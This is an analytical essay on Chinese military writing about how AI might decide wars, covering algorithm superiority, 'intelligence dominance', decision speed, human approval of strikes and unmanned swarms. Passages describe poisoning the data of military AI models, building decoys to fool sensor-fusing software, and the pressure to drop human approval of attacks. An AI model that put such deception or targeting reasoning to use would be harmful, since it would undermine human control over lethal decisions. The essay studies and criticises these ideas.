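# Chinese military writing on the "winning mechanisms" of intelligentized warfare

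## What Chinese officers mean by a "winning mechanism"

Since the mid-2010s, officers and scholars of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have debated in print how artificial intelligence will change war. They expect it to bring a new kind of war, which they call intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). They use the term "winning mechanism" (制胜机理) for the cause-and-effect explanation of why one side wins in a given form of war. The second half of the Chinese term, *jili*, is also the word chemists use for the mechanism of a reaction, the steps by which reactants become products. On this view, victory also comes about through a series of steps, and an army that understands them can prepare for a kind of war that nobody has yet fought.

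Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi explained the idea in *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* ("Focus on the main contents and design war well"), published on 20 June 2019 in PLA Daily (解放军报), the Chinese military's official newspaper. Their subject is "war design", the work of thinking through a future war before preparing for it. They write that a designer of war should study five things: the form of war, the prediction of the particular war to come, the winning mechanism, the concept for fighting, and the forces required. They put the mechanism at the centre. The concept for fighting has to follow from it, and the demand for units, weapons and training follows from the concept. Officers therefore have reason to argue over the mechanism, since an army that gets it wrong will spend money on the wrong forces.

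Wang and his co-authors define a winning mechanism as the necessary process by which the various factors in a war produce victory. They also call it the inner law of winning and the road an army must take to win. In their account, the mechanism consists of two kinds of law. Laws of war describe war as a whole, its causes, its nature and the way it changes. Laws of guiding war concern how to use that knowledge.

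The word "necessary" makes this definition demanding, because a list of advantages is not enough to meet it. Anyone who claims that better software wins wars must explain the steps that lead from the software to the enemy's defeat, and give some reason to think the enemy cannot interrupt them. But the definition also covers both descriptions and recommendations, so a writer who has only argued that the PLA should buy something can present that argument as a discovery about how wars are won.

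Wang and colleagues define a form of war (战争形态), by contrast, as the shape war takes in a given historical period, marked chiefly by the technology of its main weapons. They describe each form by its equipment, organization and way of operating. They consider a leap in equipment decisive and say that changes in the other two derive from it, but that a new form has arrived only when all three have changed in turn. They counted four forms up to 2019: war with blades, war with firearms, mechanized war and informatized war. They saw war moving toward an advanced stage of informatized war, with increasingly clear intelligent features, and did not list a fifth form. Chinese authors still disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a new form.

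Principles and tactics come further down the same chain. An article on PLA Daily's "Military Forum" page, *来一场作战指导理念创新的方法论革命* (2020) ("A revolution in method for new ideas on guiding operations"), derives the guiding ideas of operations from a grasp of the laws of operations. Commanders then use those ideas to steer a campaign. In this sense, a principle of war is an instruction, and the mechanism is the reason to follow it. Tactics are more specific. Wang and his co-authors include "main methods of fighting" in the concept for a specific war, along with the opponent, the place and the mission. For example, "a force that loses its command network can no longer act as a whole, so it loses" states a mechanism, "strike the network before the tanks" is a principle, and jamming a certain radio link at a certain hour is a tactic.

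A mechanism like the one in this illustration may hold at one level of war and fail at another. On the same newspaper page as the article on war design, Hu Jian, who had long worked on exercises, described brigade-level matches in which the attacking Red force searched for a weak point in the Blue force's defence and found none. Blue's soldiers told him that they could win even after losing their command post. Battalions and smaller units, which had rehearsed how to cooperate, carried out the defence, while brigade headquarters mostly coordinated and sent support. Hu concluded that destroying a key node becomes less valuable as one moves down from strategy to tactics. One officer's account of some exercises proves little in general, but claims about winning mechanisms need this kind of evidence.

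### From mechanized to intelligentized war

Chinese authors place AI at the end of a historical sequence, and much of their reasoning depends on that sequence. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida Masafumi, 2022) traces it to a 2013 textbook from the PLA Academy of Military Science (AMS), the army's main research institute for doctrine. According to the textbook, war depends on materials, energy and information. In mechanized warfare, an army wins by using materials and energy to destroy men and machines. Informatized warfare (信息化战争) is the PLA's name for war decided mainly by networks, sensors and control of information. In this kind of war, an army wins by coordinating its own services better and paralysing the enemy's chain of command, including by cyberattack.

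*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a survey of 52 Chinese articles for the American research organization CNA, described the steps in much the same way. Mechanization focused on platforms, such as how far a ship or tank could go and how much it could destroy. From the 1990s the focus moved to the networks that join platforms into one system, and to gathering information while denying it to the enemy. Information systems help a commander think, but in the next step, intelligentized warfare, AI takes over some of the functions that people used to perform.

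A PLA Daily article of 1 December 2020, which Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* translates in part, gives a practical reason why this step follows from the one before. Machines have become so complex that people struggle to control them, and networks produce more data, true and false together, than anyone can sort. Intelligent technology offers a way past both problems. This explains why an army would want AI, but not why AI would win a war, since the enemy has the same problems and can look for the same solution.

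The most useful starting definition of intelligentized warfare has the same gap. In a PLA Daily article of 26 July 2018, Li Shijiang, Yang Ziming and Chen Fenyou called it a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods", in the translation Iida gives. Iida places Li's group at the Joint Operations College of the PLA National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing. Their definition rests on a theory of history in which scientific advances produce new weapons, the weapons change formations, methods of fighting and military theory, and the form of war eventually changes as a result. In their account, gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, the steam engine led to fleets, tanks and aircraft, and intelligent technology will do something comparable.

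This definition is clear and fits the view that equipment comes first, but it only identifies a technology. It does not explain why one army would defeat another that also meets the definition. A separate literature on the winning mechanism addresses that question. Li Minghai of NDU's National Security College, for instance, describes war as a contest between the two sides' algorithms. The 2018 wording also did not settle usage. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most of the 52 articles they examined gave no explicit definition, and that the PLA's researchers had not agreed on one.

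### From an article to official policy

The term "intelligentized warfare" is older than the present excitement about AI. Pang Hongliang, who did much to introduce it, published a book called *Intelligentized Warfare* in 2004, according to the author note in the Japanese edition of his later book on the subject. *智能化戦争*, a page of reading notes by nishio, reproduces that author note, which lists Pang as a senior colonel and associate professor at NDU's National Security College. He held that post when the Japanese edition came out and may have held a different one earlier. On 28 January 2016 he announced in PLA Daily that the "intelligentization military revolution" was dawning.

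Elsa Kania (2017), in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*, cites Pang's article as a sign of how closely the PLA was studying American plans, above all the Third Offset. This was the Pentagon's programme for keeping its lead through AI and autonomous systems. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Chinese officers held workshops on the match, and by April *China Military Science* had printed a summary of one about its implications for command decisions. Kania argues that the match shaped the PLA's ideas about AI at this stage more than any war did. The dates support a slightly weaker claim, since Pang had already written about the subject with the Americans in view, and AlphaGo then gave it a far larger audience.

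Soon afterwards, on 18 October 2017, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" in his report to the Communist Party's Nineteenth Congress. In its 2015 defence white paper, the government had written that the form of war was evolving faster toward informatization. In the white paper of 24 July 2019, it repeated this point and added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, singled out this addition as a new official judgment on the form of war.

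In 2020 the idea entered the plans for building the forces. Xi spoke of intelligentization at a Politburo study session in July. The Party's proposal for the next five-year plan, published on 3 November, called for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. On 26 November Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Party's top military body, wrote in the People's Daily that mechanization is the base, informatization leads, and intelligentization gives the direction. The PLA was not to wait to finish one before starting the next. On the same day the defence ministry declared mechanization "basically" accomplished, although Pekingnology points out that in mid-2019 the official line was still that the task was incomplete. Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at AMS, was more frank that November, writing that the PLA's intelligent development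 had only just started and that its mechanization and informatization were insufficient.

The publicly stated aim of the PLA's force-building changed in 2020. Pekingnology calls this a change in the PLA's "guidelines", a term easily confused with the military strategic guidelines (军事战略方针), which serve as China's military strategy. Those are separate, and the Central Military Commission has not published them in recent years. In December 2024, *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, still gave the strategic guideline as winning informatized wars and described a change to intelligentized wars as possible in the future.

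In his report to the Twentieth Party Congress in October 2022, Xi told the armed forces to study the features and laws of informatized and intelligentized warfare and to develop the strategy and tactics of people's war, Mao's doctrine of fighting with a mobilized population. A commentator in PLA Daily (2023) drew the traditional conclusion from the second instruction, that people, not things, are the main factor that decides a war. Anyone who argues that the winning mechanism lies in software has to reconcile that claim with this doctrine.

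### Who writes, and with what authority

Many of the authors come from NDU and AMS. NDU trains commanders from the rank of senior colonel upward, so its teachers write for people who may one day run a campaign. AMS does research, and in autumn 2019 its staff wrote a weekly series in PLA Daily on military data. Officers at the service colleges also write, including teachers at the Army Infantry College, the Naval University of Engineering and the Army Academy of Armored Forces.

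The English names are easy to confuse. The National University of Defense Technology (国防科技大学) is a different PLA school, where engineers build things such as software to support command. Washington also has a National Defense University, where some of the best-known foreign readers of PLA texts work.

PLA Daily dominates the debate, especially through its "Military Forum" page, which printed the article on war design. Of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected from October 2017 to December 2020, 69 percent came from PLA Daily. Another 9 percent came from Study Times (学习时报), the newspaper of the Party's Central Party School, which officials read. In March 2020 it published Chen Dongheng's piece on grasping the winning mechanism of intelligentized warfare. The survey covered only six outlets, so the percentages describe the open press, not anything PLA researchers write for internal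 readers.

Leaders' speeches, Party documents and white papers are the most authoritative of these texts, because they state what the leadership has decided or is willing to announce. They are also the least informative on this subject, and none of the official passages quoted above describes a winning mechanism.

Textbooks come next, and the important one is NDU's *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学) of August 2020. Its chief editor was Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then deputy commandant of NDU and, according to the *CV of Xiao Tianliang* (2023), later its president. Joel Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021) compares the book with the 2017 edition. Wuthnow does not regard it as doctrine in itself, but thinks its authors had probably seen classified material, including the strategic guidelines. In the postscript, they give the shift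 from informatization to intelligentization as one reason for the revision, and most of the chapters on the services now call for intelligentized capabilities.

Analysts disagree somewhat about how far the book goes. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads it as making intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. The passage Wuthnow quotes is more cautious. It says that the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars" are becoming more apparent, which makes intelligence one feature of informatized war. Wuthnow found no fundamental rethinking of strategy in the book, and his reading is the safer one.

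Signed newspaper articles rank lowest, but they contain nearly all the detailed argument about winning mechanisms. They are edited opinion pieces, and the "Military Forum" page names the responsible editor. The editor can reject what the Party would not tolerate, but publication does not make a piece policy. The page has even carried criticism of the genre. Hu Jian wrote there that the PLA had adopted some foreign theories uncritically and had produced a certain amount of academic "rubbish" as a result. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that these articles are not research publications and often give little attention to whether the systems they describe could be built.

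## Better algorithms and "intelligence dominance"

Two of these signed articles, both by Li Minghai, had foreign readers soon after they appeared in early 2019. The headline of the first, published in PLA Daily on 15 January, was a question about what had changed in the winning mechanism of intelligentized warfare. Li answered that the contest between systems was giving way to an "algorithm game" (算法博弈), in which superior algorithms would bring superiority in the war as a whole. The second article covered the same mechanism and appeared in that year's second issue of *Qianxian* (前线), a Party magazine. A Chinese social-science website reposted it on 22 February.

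Foreign accounts differ on the article's date and on who Li was. The Washington Times (2019) dated the newspaper article 19 January, but the copy on the website of Xinhua, the state news agency, is dated 15 January, so it was out by then. Brent Eastwood, in the Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* (2019), identified Li as an analyst at PLA Daily, while CCAS's *CHINA-PLA*, an Indian digest, called him director of an NDU institute. Li's own byline is more reliable. He signed a February 2018 article in the newspaper Global Times, *用智能化应对网络空间战* ("Meeting cyberwar with intelligentization"), as deputy director of NDU's War and Crisis Response Training Center. His field was therefore crisis training rather than software, and his 2019 article is much clearer about what algorithms would do for a commander than about how anyone would build them. Eastwood similarly complains that Li gives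 no concrete steps toward his "cloud brain", a network that would link combat units to shared machine judgment.

According to the newspaper article, commanders grope in a "fog" when their army cannot process data in time. Algorithms clear the backlog in this account, so the side with the better ones sees the battlefield more clearly, predicts how it will develop and finds the best way to fight. In The Washington Times' translation, that side can achieve the aim of "prevailing before battle starts". Li expected "digital staff officers" to take over part of the planning, and quantum computers to speed it up further.

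That account of fog matters because faster data processing can eliminate fog only if it consists entirely of unread data. Commanders are also ignorant of things that no sensor recorded and things that the enemy has not yet decided. Li's own term, *boyi* (博弈), reflects this difficulty. It means a game in the sense of game theory, where each player's best move depends on the other's, and an opponent who knows that someone is predicting him can change his move.

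### The link to controlling escalation

Howard Wang and John Dotson connected Li's idea to the older Chinese ambition of "war control" in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (2019), also for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. In 2013 AMS strategists had defined war control as the ability to regulate the intensity and scope of fighting precisely enough to serve national policy. They held that a war must not threaten the survival of the state, cause simultaneous crises at home and abroad, fundamentally damage the economy, or upset the country's long-term development goals. Within those limits, PLA theorists regard deliberate escalation as a usable tool. To use it safely, a commander has to direct his own troops, restrict the enemy's choices, and foresee how the enemy will react. Wang and Dotson considered this beyond human ability, and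 suggested that machine prediction might make it look feasible to Chinese strategists.

Wang and Dotson infer the connection to escalation. The passages they quote from Li concern prediction and victory and do not mention escalation. They also note that Li's ideas had not entered any formal doctrine that they knew of, and that nobody could tell whether PLA commanders would give up decisions to a computer. Still, their inference is consistent with NBR's *Planning for Escalation*, an American study of two decades of Chinese writing, which describes a shared belief that planners can forecast and calculate the course of a conflict. According to the study, PLA planners dislike uncertainty more than risk, and seldom consider that the other side may misread a step meant to calm the situation. Better battlefield software would do little to prevent such misreadings, because they depend on what the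 enemy's leaders fear, not on where their forces are. Striking the enemy's information systems could make escalation harder to control, because leaders who have lost contact with their forces cannot easily hold them back.

### From data to victory

Li's claim assumes that AI can turn data into sound judgments about a battle, that the side with better data, computing power and algorithms will judge better than its enemy, and that better judgment outweighs numbers and firepower.

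Chinese confidence that software can judge a battle owes much to AlphaGo. According to Lawfare, PLA strategists took its success as a sign that AI could help to command in war. But Go is easier for software than war, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. An article on precision strikes in PLA Daily of 18 March 2021 asserts that American forces found Osama bin Laden in 2011 through big-data analysis. American accounts give most of the credit to years of work on identifying and following his courier. Even if the assertion were right, finding a man who stayed in one house for years is very different from forecasting what an army will do.

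He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong gave a much more concrete account in PLA Daily on 28 July 2026, describing how to find and disable enemy command posts. These posts now look so much like other sites that images of them can easily mislead. But a headquarters leaves traces as it works: a rhythm of decisions, a pattern in who communicates with whom, and a characteristic use of power. A trained model compares these traces with infrared readings, terrain and the timing of radio traffic, and combines the probabilities instead of relying on one decisive sign. A headquarters that goes silent returns to the tracking list as soon as it transmits again.

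This example also shows that the premise holds only if the enemy's activity leaves traces that sensors can detect, those traces differ between the things a commander wants to tell apart, and a pattern learned last month still holds today. Locating a headquarters may well meet these conditions, but predicting where its commander will attack next week may not, because he may not have decided yet.

Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng make the fullest argument that better resources bring better judgment, in PLA Daily of 11 February 2020. They want the army to build separate advantages in data, computing power and algorithms. It would gain the data advantage by linking satellites, drones, undersea sensors and electronic surveillance on a common grid of time and place. Computing power would let it connect separate records and combine images, text and signals. Algorithms would then search for relations that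 nobody could find by logical deduction, and would train in simulated battles until they matured.

These advantages tend to multiply rather than add, so a failure in one can waste the rest. A faster computer does not help an army whose sensors were watching the wrong valley. The data must also be about the current enemy, and a huge archive of an army's own exercises may contain little about him. Relations that no one can derive by reasoning are risky to rely on, because the staff will not know when those relations no longer hold. Zhang Xicheng, writing in PLA Daily on 25 November 2026, still calls data the "new ammunition" and algorithms the key to victory. But he warns that advanced machines remain "technological ornaments" where data do not flow and trained people are missing, and he complains that some units use new equipment in old ways.

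The premise about numbers and firepower has the least support. He, Xu and Liu argue that a small warhead can have the same effect as a heavy one if it hits the part of a headquarters that makes or distributes decisions, because the failure then spreads through the enemy's whole system. This holds only if the enemy depends on that part, and Hu Jian's exercise battalions could fight on without their command post.

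Better judgment also needs weapons to act with. A defender who correctly foresees an attack by a hundred missiles but has only forty interceptors will still take hits. Li Wei and Zhao concede this when they write that the advantage must ultimately be realized in the weapons. Li Minghai goes further, though he does not remark on it. In the same article in which he says algorithms decide the war, he expects large clusters of robots to release more power than a nuclear explosion, as The Washington Times reported, which is an argument for numbers. The premise is safer in a weaker form, that better judgment decides between forces of roughly similar strength and lets a somewhat weaker one win.

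### What intelligence dominance is

Chinese authors call a lead of this kind intelligence dominance (制智权). *Zhi* (智) means intelligence in the sense of intellect, not espionage. A side has intelligence dominance when its people and machines together think better than the enemy's and it can also degrade the enemy's thinking. Li Wei and Zhao describe it as the key support for victory in joint operations, in which several services fight together. They want the enemy to keep observing and orienting without ever reaching a decision.

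They also write that informatized warfare has people "in the loop" and intelligentized warfare has data there. In context, this is a statement about what limits performance, not a plan to remove the person who must approve an attack, which is what "human in the loop" refers to in Western debates about autonomous weapons. In their account, informatized operations depend mainly on how well people think and how much their information systems can handle, whereas in intelligentized operations the two sides compete first for control of data. Machines take over most of the sorting of reconnaissance, with people assisting them, but the algorithms are still aids to decision-making. On the same newspaper page, Zhao Guolin and two co-authors still write of a human in the loop in cyber and electronic warfare, so the editors evidently saw no new rule on who may order an attack.

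The term "intelligence dominance" copies the form of older ones, such as command of the sea (制海权) and command of the air (制空权). If a column of trucks crosses a river at night, command of the air determines whose aircraft can fly over the crossing. Information dominance (制信息权) determines which side can receive and pass on pictures of it, and whose radios fail under jamming. Intelligence dominance determines which side works out, soon enough to act, that the trucks carry missile crews rather than food. Influencing enemy minds would mean trying to make the drivers desert.

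In practice the last two overlap. Kuang Dong's article, also on the page of 11 February 2020, is about influence in the old sense of provoking or dividing enemy generals, breaking their troops' morale and frightening the population, none of which requires an algorithm. But Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, whom Eastwood cites, write of "cognitive confrontation", in which an army damages or disrupts the enemy's understanding of the battle. This includes deceiving a computer as well as confusing a general. Li Minghai himself mixed the two in his 2018 Global Times article, which listed "cultural cold war" and other forms of thought control among the intelligentized ways of fighting, alongside unmanned search and strike. A PLA Daily article of 28 April 2020 lists control of cognition and control of intelligence separately, but assigns both to informatized warfare.

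The comparison with air power makes "intelligence dominance" seem better defined than it is. Observers can tell who commands the air because only one side's aircraft are flying, but no similar sign shows before the fighting starts which side thinks better. If analysts attribute intelligence dominance afterwards to whichever side won, the claim that it brings victory is true by definition and useless for planning. To avoid this, its advocates would need a measure they could take in advance, such as how often each side's software identifies targets correctly when an opponent is trying to mislead it.

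### False data, unfamiliar enemies and equal software

An enemy can corrupt judgment by deceiving sensors during the battle, with decoys and false radio traffic, or by poisoning the data a model learns from beforehand. PLA authors have known this for years. A contributor to PLA Daily wrote on 7 May 2020 that algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data, and that breaking into an opponent's systems is normal in war.

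In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article on Chinese war-gaming for Taiwan's naval journal, Chang Chih-wei fears that PLA decision systems can fill in the missing parts of a picture and so expose forces that Taiwan's navy has hidden. Chang recommends contaminating the data and setting tactical decoys to disrupt the software's performance.

The usual answer to deception is cross-checking of the kind that He, Xu and Liu describe. It does make deception harder, but how much harder depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose a decoy fools each of three sensors one time in five. If their errors are independent, it fools all three in one case out of 125. But an enemy who learns which traces the model uses will build a decoy that imitates heat, movement and radio traffic together, and that decoy may fool all three sensors nearly as often as it fools one.

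Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, in PLA Daily of 12 November 2026, also warn that in a tightly connected force, one deceived node can pass its error on through automatic decisions until the whole system collapses. They want monitoring software that isolates faults, and a switch to human judgment whenever the system's confidence is low. The switch works against noise but less well against skilled poisoning, which leaves a model confident and wrong.

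China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, and has no combat data on the opponents it now prepares to fight. Simulation is the obvious substitute. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019), by Elsa Kania, describes PLA experiments with AI in war games, in which NDU took a leading part, and traces military use of expert systems back to the late 1980s. War games can teach officers a lot, but a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect, so a model that trains against it also learns their assumptions.

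If both sides have similar models that produce the same conclusions from similar data, neither gains an advantage, and the result depends again on weapons, geography and numbers. Game theory also limits what even a better program can predict. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern road, and the defender can block only one. If the attacker chooses by a secret coin toss, the defender's software will pick the right road half the time, however good it is. Superior algorithms still help against an enemy who has habits or who cannot hide his preparations once he has chosen, but they cannot deliver the accurate prediction that Li promised against one who deliberately randomizes.

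### Learning during the war

By 2026, several authors in PLA Daily were arguing that the advantage comes from improving a system faster during the war rather than from starting with the better one. Sheng and colleagues write that no advantage set up in advance will last. The newspaper prints these authors' names without their units, as it did with Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng, so the articles do not show whether any of them work at NDU or AMS. An earlier analysis in War on the Rocks had already interpreted the PLA's goal as adapting its whole system of forces faster than the enemy adapts its own.

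Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei described the mechanism in PLA Daily on 3 November 2026. They argue that in peacetime an army cannot obtain much real, detailed information about its opponent, which limits its software. Once fighting begins, the enemy reveals how its equipment performs and which tactics it had kept in reserve, so a small sample of data becomes a large one. The force can learn from this data in three ways. A single aircraft or vehicle can revise its own rules, even when communications are poor. The force can also feed real data into a digital copy of the battlefield, test new software there and send the improved version to the actual systems. Finally, each platform can upload its experience to a "combat cloud" for the others to download.

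Some Chinese military writers picture a fighter jet that encounters a new enemy tactic and, within minutes, sends a countermeasure to aircraft fighting elsewhere. A secret weapon would then surprise the force only once and in one place. These writers expect the gap between the two sides to widen the longer the war lasts, and conclude that the side that evolves faster will win.

This is a better argument than the one from 2019, because it identifies a cause and allows for ignorance at the start. But the prediction of a widening gap depends on the assumption that later rounds of learning help as much as earlier ones. Suppose each round makes a force 5 percent more effective, and one side needs two days for a round while the other needs three. After thirty days the faster side has completed fifteen rounds against ten and leads by about 28 percent. After sixty days it leads by about 63 percent.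 If each round brings less than the one before, as often happens once the easy faults are fixed, the slower side catches up instead. The paper's evidence fits this second pattern at least as well. It cites recent local wars in which drone and counter-drone forces repeatedly defeated a method, upgraded it and defeated it again, so that the lead kept changing hands.

The old problem of deception also applies to the new argument. An enemy who knows that a force learns from its first battles can behave misleadingly in them and change his methods afterwards. He can also attack the software updates. Yuan and colleagues recommend finding out when and how an opponent's platforms receive them, and blocking them. Nine days later, Sheng and colleagues called for stability tests before any intelligent system goes into use. A countermeasure that reaches other pilots within minutes leaves little time for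 such tests, and an army that skips them may spread mistakes just as quickly.

Some authors also promise less from prediction. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng wrote in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026 that commanders should stop looking for the optimal plan, because the optimum keeps shifting while both sides act. Software should instead list the possible plans quickly and estimate the chances and costs of each, and the commander should choose the most adaptable. They want commanders to treat the enemy's intentions the same way, as a set of possibilities, each with a probability. Their claim is easier to believe than Li's promise of accurate forecasts and the best method of fighting, but it no longer amounts to winning before the battle starts.

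## Faster decisions and unmanned swarms

Chinese authors also value military software because it saves time. They usually explain this benefit with the OODA loop, a model that the American air force officer John Boyd developed. A force observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. Its action changes the situation, so the force has to observe again.

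Suppose Red completes this loop in ten minutes and Blue needs thirty. By the time Blue's first order takes effect, Red has acted three times, and the order is based on a situation that no longer exists. If this continues, Blue's decisions stay out of date, and its commanders eventually lose track of the battle. This is a fairly complete winning mechanism because it explains how the advantage leads to the enemy's failure. But it assumes that all three of Red's actions matter to Blue. An order to hold a bridge, for example, is just as good after half an hour if Blue's troops are still on the bridge.

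### The shrinking loop

Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu wrote in PLA Daily on 18 May 2021 that the loop had shortened from about 3 days in the Gulf War of 1991 to 3 hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck their targets in close to real time. Li, Zhang and Cao conclude that war is entering an age of "instant kills".

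They give no source for these figures and do not explain whose loop they mean. The series also seems to mix measurements of different processes. Coalition planners in 1991 needed two to three days to prepare each day's schedule of air missions, so the first figure may refer to the time needed to plan a whole day's bombing. Nineteen or ten minutes sounds more like the time between spotting one target and hitting it. The entry for 2020 concerns drones that carry both a camera and a weapon. Such drones can strike what they see almost at once, but this has little to do with how long Azerbaijan's commanders took to plan an offensive.

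Even if every figure is right, the gains were shrinking. The loop shortened by a factor of 24 between 1991 and 1999, about nine between 1999 and 2001, and just under two between 2001 and 2003. Yuan Yi and his co-authors, who argued for learning during the war, write in PLA Daily of 3 November 2026 that the faster side still beats the slower one, but that faster weapons and command systems are approaching physical limits and bring sharply diminishing returns.

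A short loop has not reliably decided wars either. The Taliban took Kabul three months after Li Shihua's article appeared, although American forces had supposedly needed only 19 minutes per loop when they drove the Taliban out in 2001. On the same newspaper page, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao offer Kosovo as a counterexample, writing that the Yugoslav army hid its equipment in mountains and forests and kept more than 80 percent of its fighting power through 78 days of NATO bombing. They too give no source, but the reasoning is sound, since a loop that starts with observation cannot start until there is something to observe. They also advise a force to scatter after each attack, before the enemy has completed one loop. The enemy's decisions are then out of date, even if the force decides no faster than the enemy does.

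### Where the time goes

Suppose a force needs 2 minutes to sense a target, 10 to analyse what it has found, 5 for a commander to approve the attack and 3 to strike, so the whole loop takes 20 minutes. If software cuts the analysis to 10 seconds, the loop takes 10 minutes and 10 seconds, and approval's share of that time rises from a quarter to about half. Still faster analysis could save at most another 10 seconds, so anyone who wants a much shorter loop has a reason to cut back human approval. Dropping it would bring the total down to just over 5 minutes.

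A program may also propose targets faster than a commander can review them. If it needs 10 seconds per target, it could propose 360 an hour, while a commander who takes 5 minutes over each can approve 12. He can ignore most of the proposals, approve them in batches, or approve them without review. If he approves them without review, he remains part of the procedure but controls very little.

Whether saving the last 5 minutes matters depends on the target. If a missile launcher stays in one place for 15 minutes, the 20-minute loop is too slow but the 10-minute loop is fast enough, so removing the commander's approval gains nothing. If the launcher drives off after 8 minutes, only the loop without approval is fast enough. The case for giving up approval therefore depends on how many important targets move too soon for the 10-minute loop but not for the loop without approval. Li Shihua and his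 co-authors do not estimate that number.

So far, Chinese units seem to be saving time mainly on passing messages. In a PLA Daily report of 20 July 2026, a commander described the old sequence for attacking a valuable target: find, report, verify, calculate, request, approve, issue the order, transmit it. By the end, the target had often moved. Now, he said, the system detects at once when a target moves, and the order reaches the troops as soon as the commander has finished judging the situation. The commander still makes that judgment, but the description of the new procedure doesn't mention a request to a superior. He gave no times for either procedure, so the time saved is unknown.

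Four days earlier, a PLA Daily reporter had watched a demonstration in which combat units claimed simulated targets the way delivery riders grab orders on an app. The system took into account each unit's position and weapons, and the commander picked from a list of suggested responses. Choosing from a list helps a commander decide faster, but it also makes him depend on the software to include the right options.

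Most PLA authors who discuss the delay caused by human decision-making want to keep some of it. In a PLA Daily article of 18 March 2021 on precision strikes, Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili expect AI to help find targets and lay out plans so that the commander can decide quickly, but they insist that people decide whether, when and how to strike. A PLA Daily article of 3 December 2026 likewise reserves value judgments and final responsibility for humans.

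### Fast mistakes and first strikes

Li Minghai's "digital staff officers" of 2019 were machines. In a PLA Daily report of 19 July 2026, a very similar phrase (数智参谋) is the nickname of a team of military programmers whose average age is under thirty. One of the team's engineers equated speed with the chance of winning. But the team's early model calculated quickly and was still badly wrong about the area a unit's fire would cover. It became useful only after the programmers retrained it on data recorded in real exercises.

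The number of errors of this kind increases with speed. If a human staff assesses 12 targets an hour and gets one wrong, a program with the same error rate that assesses 360 an hour gets 30 wrong. Thirty strikes may go astray before anyone notices the fault, whereas the slower staff would have made one mistake and perhaps learned from it.

Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng want commanders to stop looking for the optimal plan, partly because there is too little time to find it. In PLA Daily they observe that commanders who follow the traditional steps of finding a target, judging the enemy's intention and making a decision often finish after the battlefield has changed. They recommend a satisfactory answer in time over the best answer too late. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice "satisficing", and it makes sense for decisions that a commander can correct in the next decision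 loop. A commander who sends a reserve battalion to a merely adequate road can redirect it twenty minutes later, but he cannot take back a missile that has hit the wrong headquarters. The standard for "satisfactory" therefore has to rise with the harm a mistake would do.

The most serious objection to speed came from within the PLA's own debate. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned in PLA Daily of 7 May 2020 that when AI speeds up one side's decisions, the other side has less time to react. A government that fears it will have no time to respond has a stronger reason to strike first, and its opponent, knowing this, does too, even if neither wants a war. Xu and Yang add that if machines take over strategic decisions, a misjudgment could be devastating. They do not expect this danger to stop anyone, because no great power will risk falling behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each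 side's attempt to protect itself leaves both less safe.

In PLA Daily, Lu and Liu advise troops to survive by pre-emptively attacking enemy bases, ports, airfields and assembly areas, on the ground that attack is the best defence. They are writing about how to protect troops in battle, not about how to start a war, but a leader in a crisis could use the same reasoning to justify striking first. They also advise troops to hide and disperse, which reduces the incentive to strike first because a force that expects to survive the first blow can wait and check whether the warning was real.

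Li Shihua's group is also uneasy. In the same article where they announce instant kills, they describe AI systems as full of "black boxes" and write that more autonomous machines carry greater potential risk. They worry most about a war fought mainly between unmanned systems.

### The case for swarms

A swarm comes closer to that kind of war because its vehicles coordinate among themselves. In PLA Daily of 29 October 2026, Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng call for swarms that assess the situation, divide up the targets and attack with less dependence on orders from the rear. This would remove some of the waiting for orders, though most of Wang and Yan's argument is about numbers.

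Chinese military writers want unmanned vehicles to be cheap enough to lose. They say manufacturers should adapt commercial technology, build from standard modules, and limit the vehicles to reconnaissance, jamming and strike. Commanders can then send them into airspace where they would hesitate to risk a pilot. The swarm attacks from several directions at once, so the defenders face more targets than they can handle. Because the vehicles are dispersed and can take over each other's tasks, the rest can continue when some are lost. A well-designed swarm does not depend on any single vehicle, whereas a conventional formation may fail when it loses its command aircraft.

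Li Zuohu and Wang Kui describe a similar structure in PLA Daily of 26 November 2026, with many small groups that commanders can split up and recombine as the task requires. They propose judging such forces by how accurately they complete a task, how well they survive and what share of resources they use up, rather than by tonnage, size or total firepower. This suggestion is useful because an army could then test in exercises whether a swarm is better value than the weapons it replaces.

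A large enough swarm can use up a base's interceptor missiles, which military writers call saturation. Suppose 100 drones attack a base that has 60 missiles, and each missile has an 80 percent chance of stopping one drone. The missiles stop about 48 drones and 52 get through, of which 12 survive a missile and 40 never face one. Even perfect missiles would let those 40 pass. Once the missiles are gone, every additional drone gets through, so about 102 out of 150 would reach the base.

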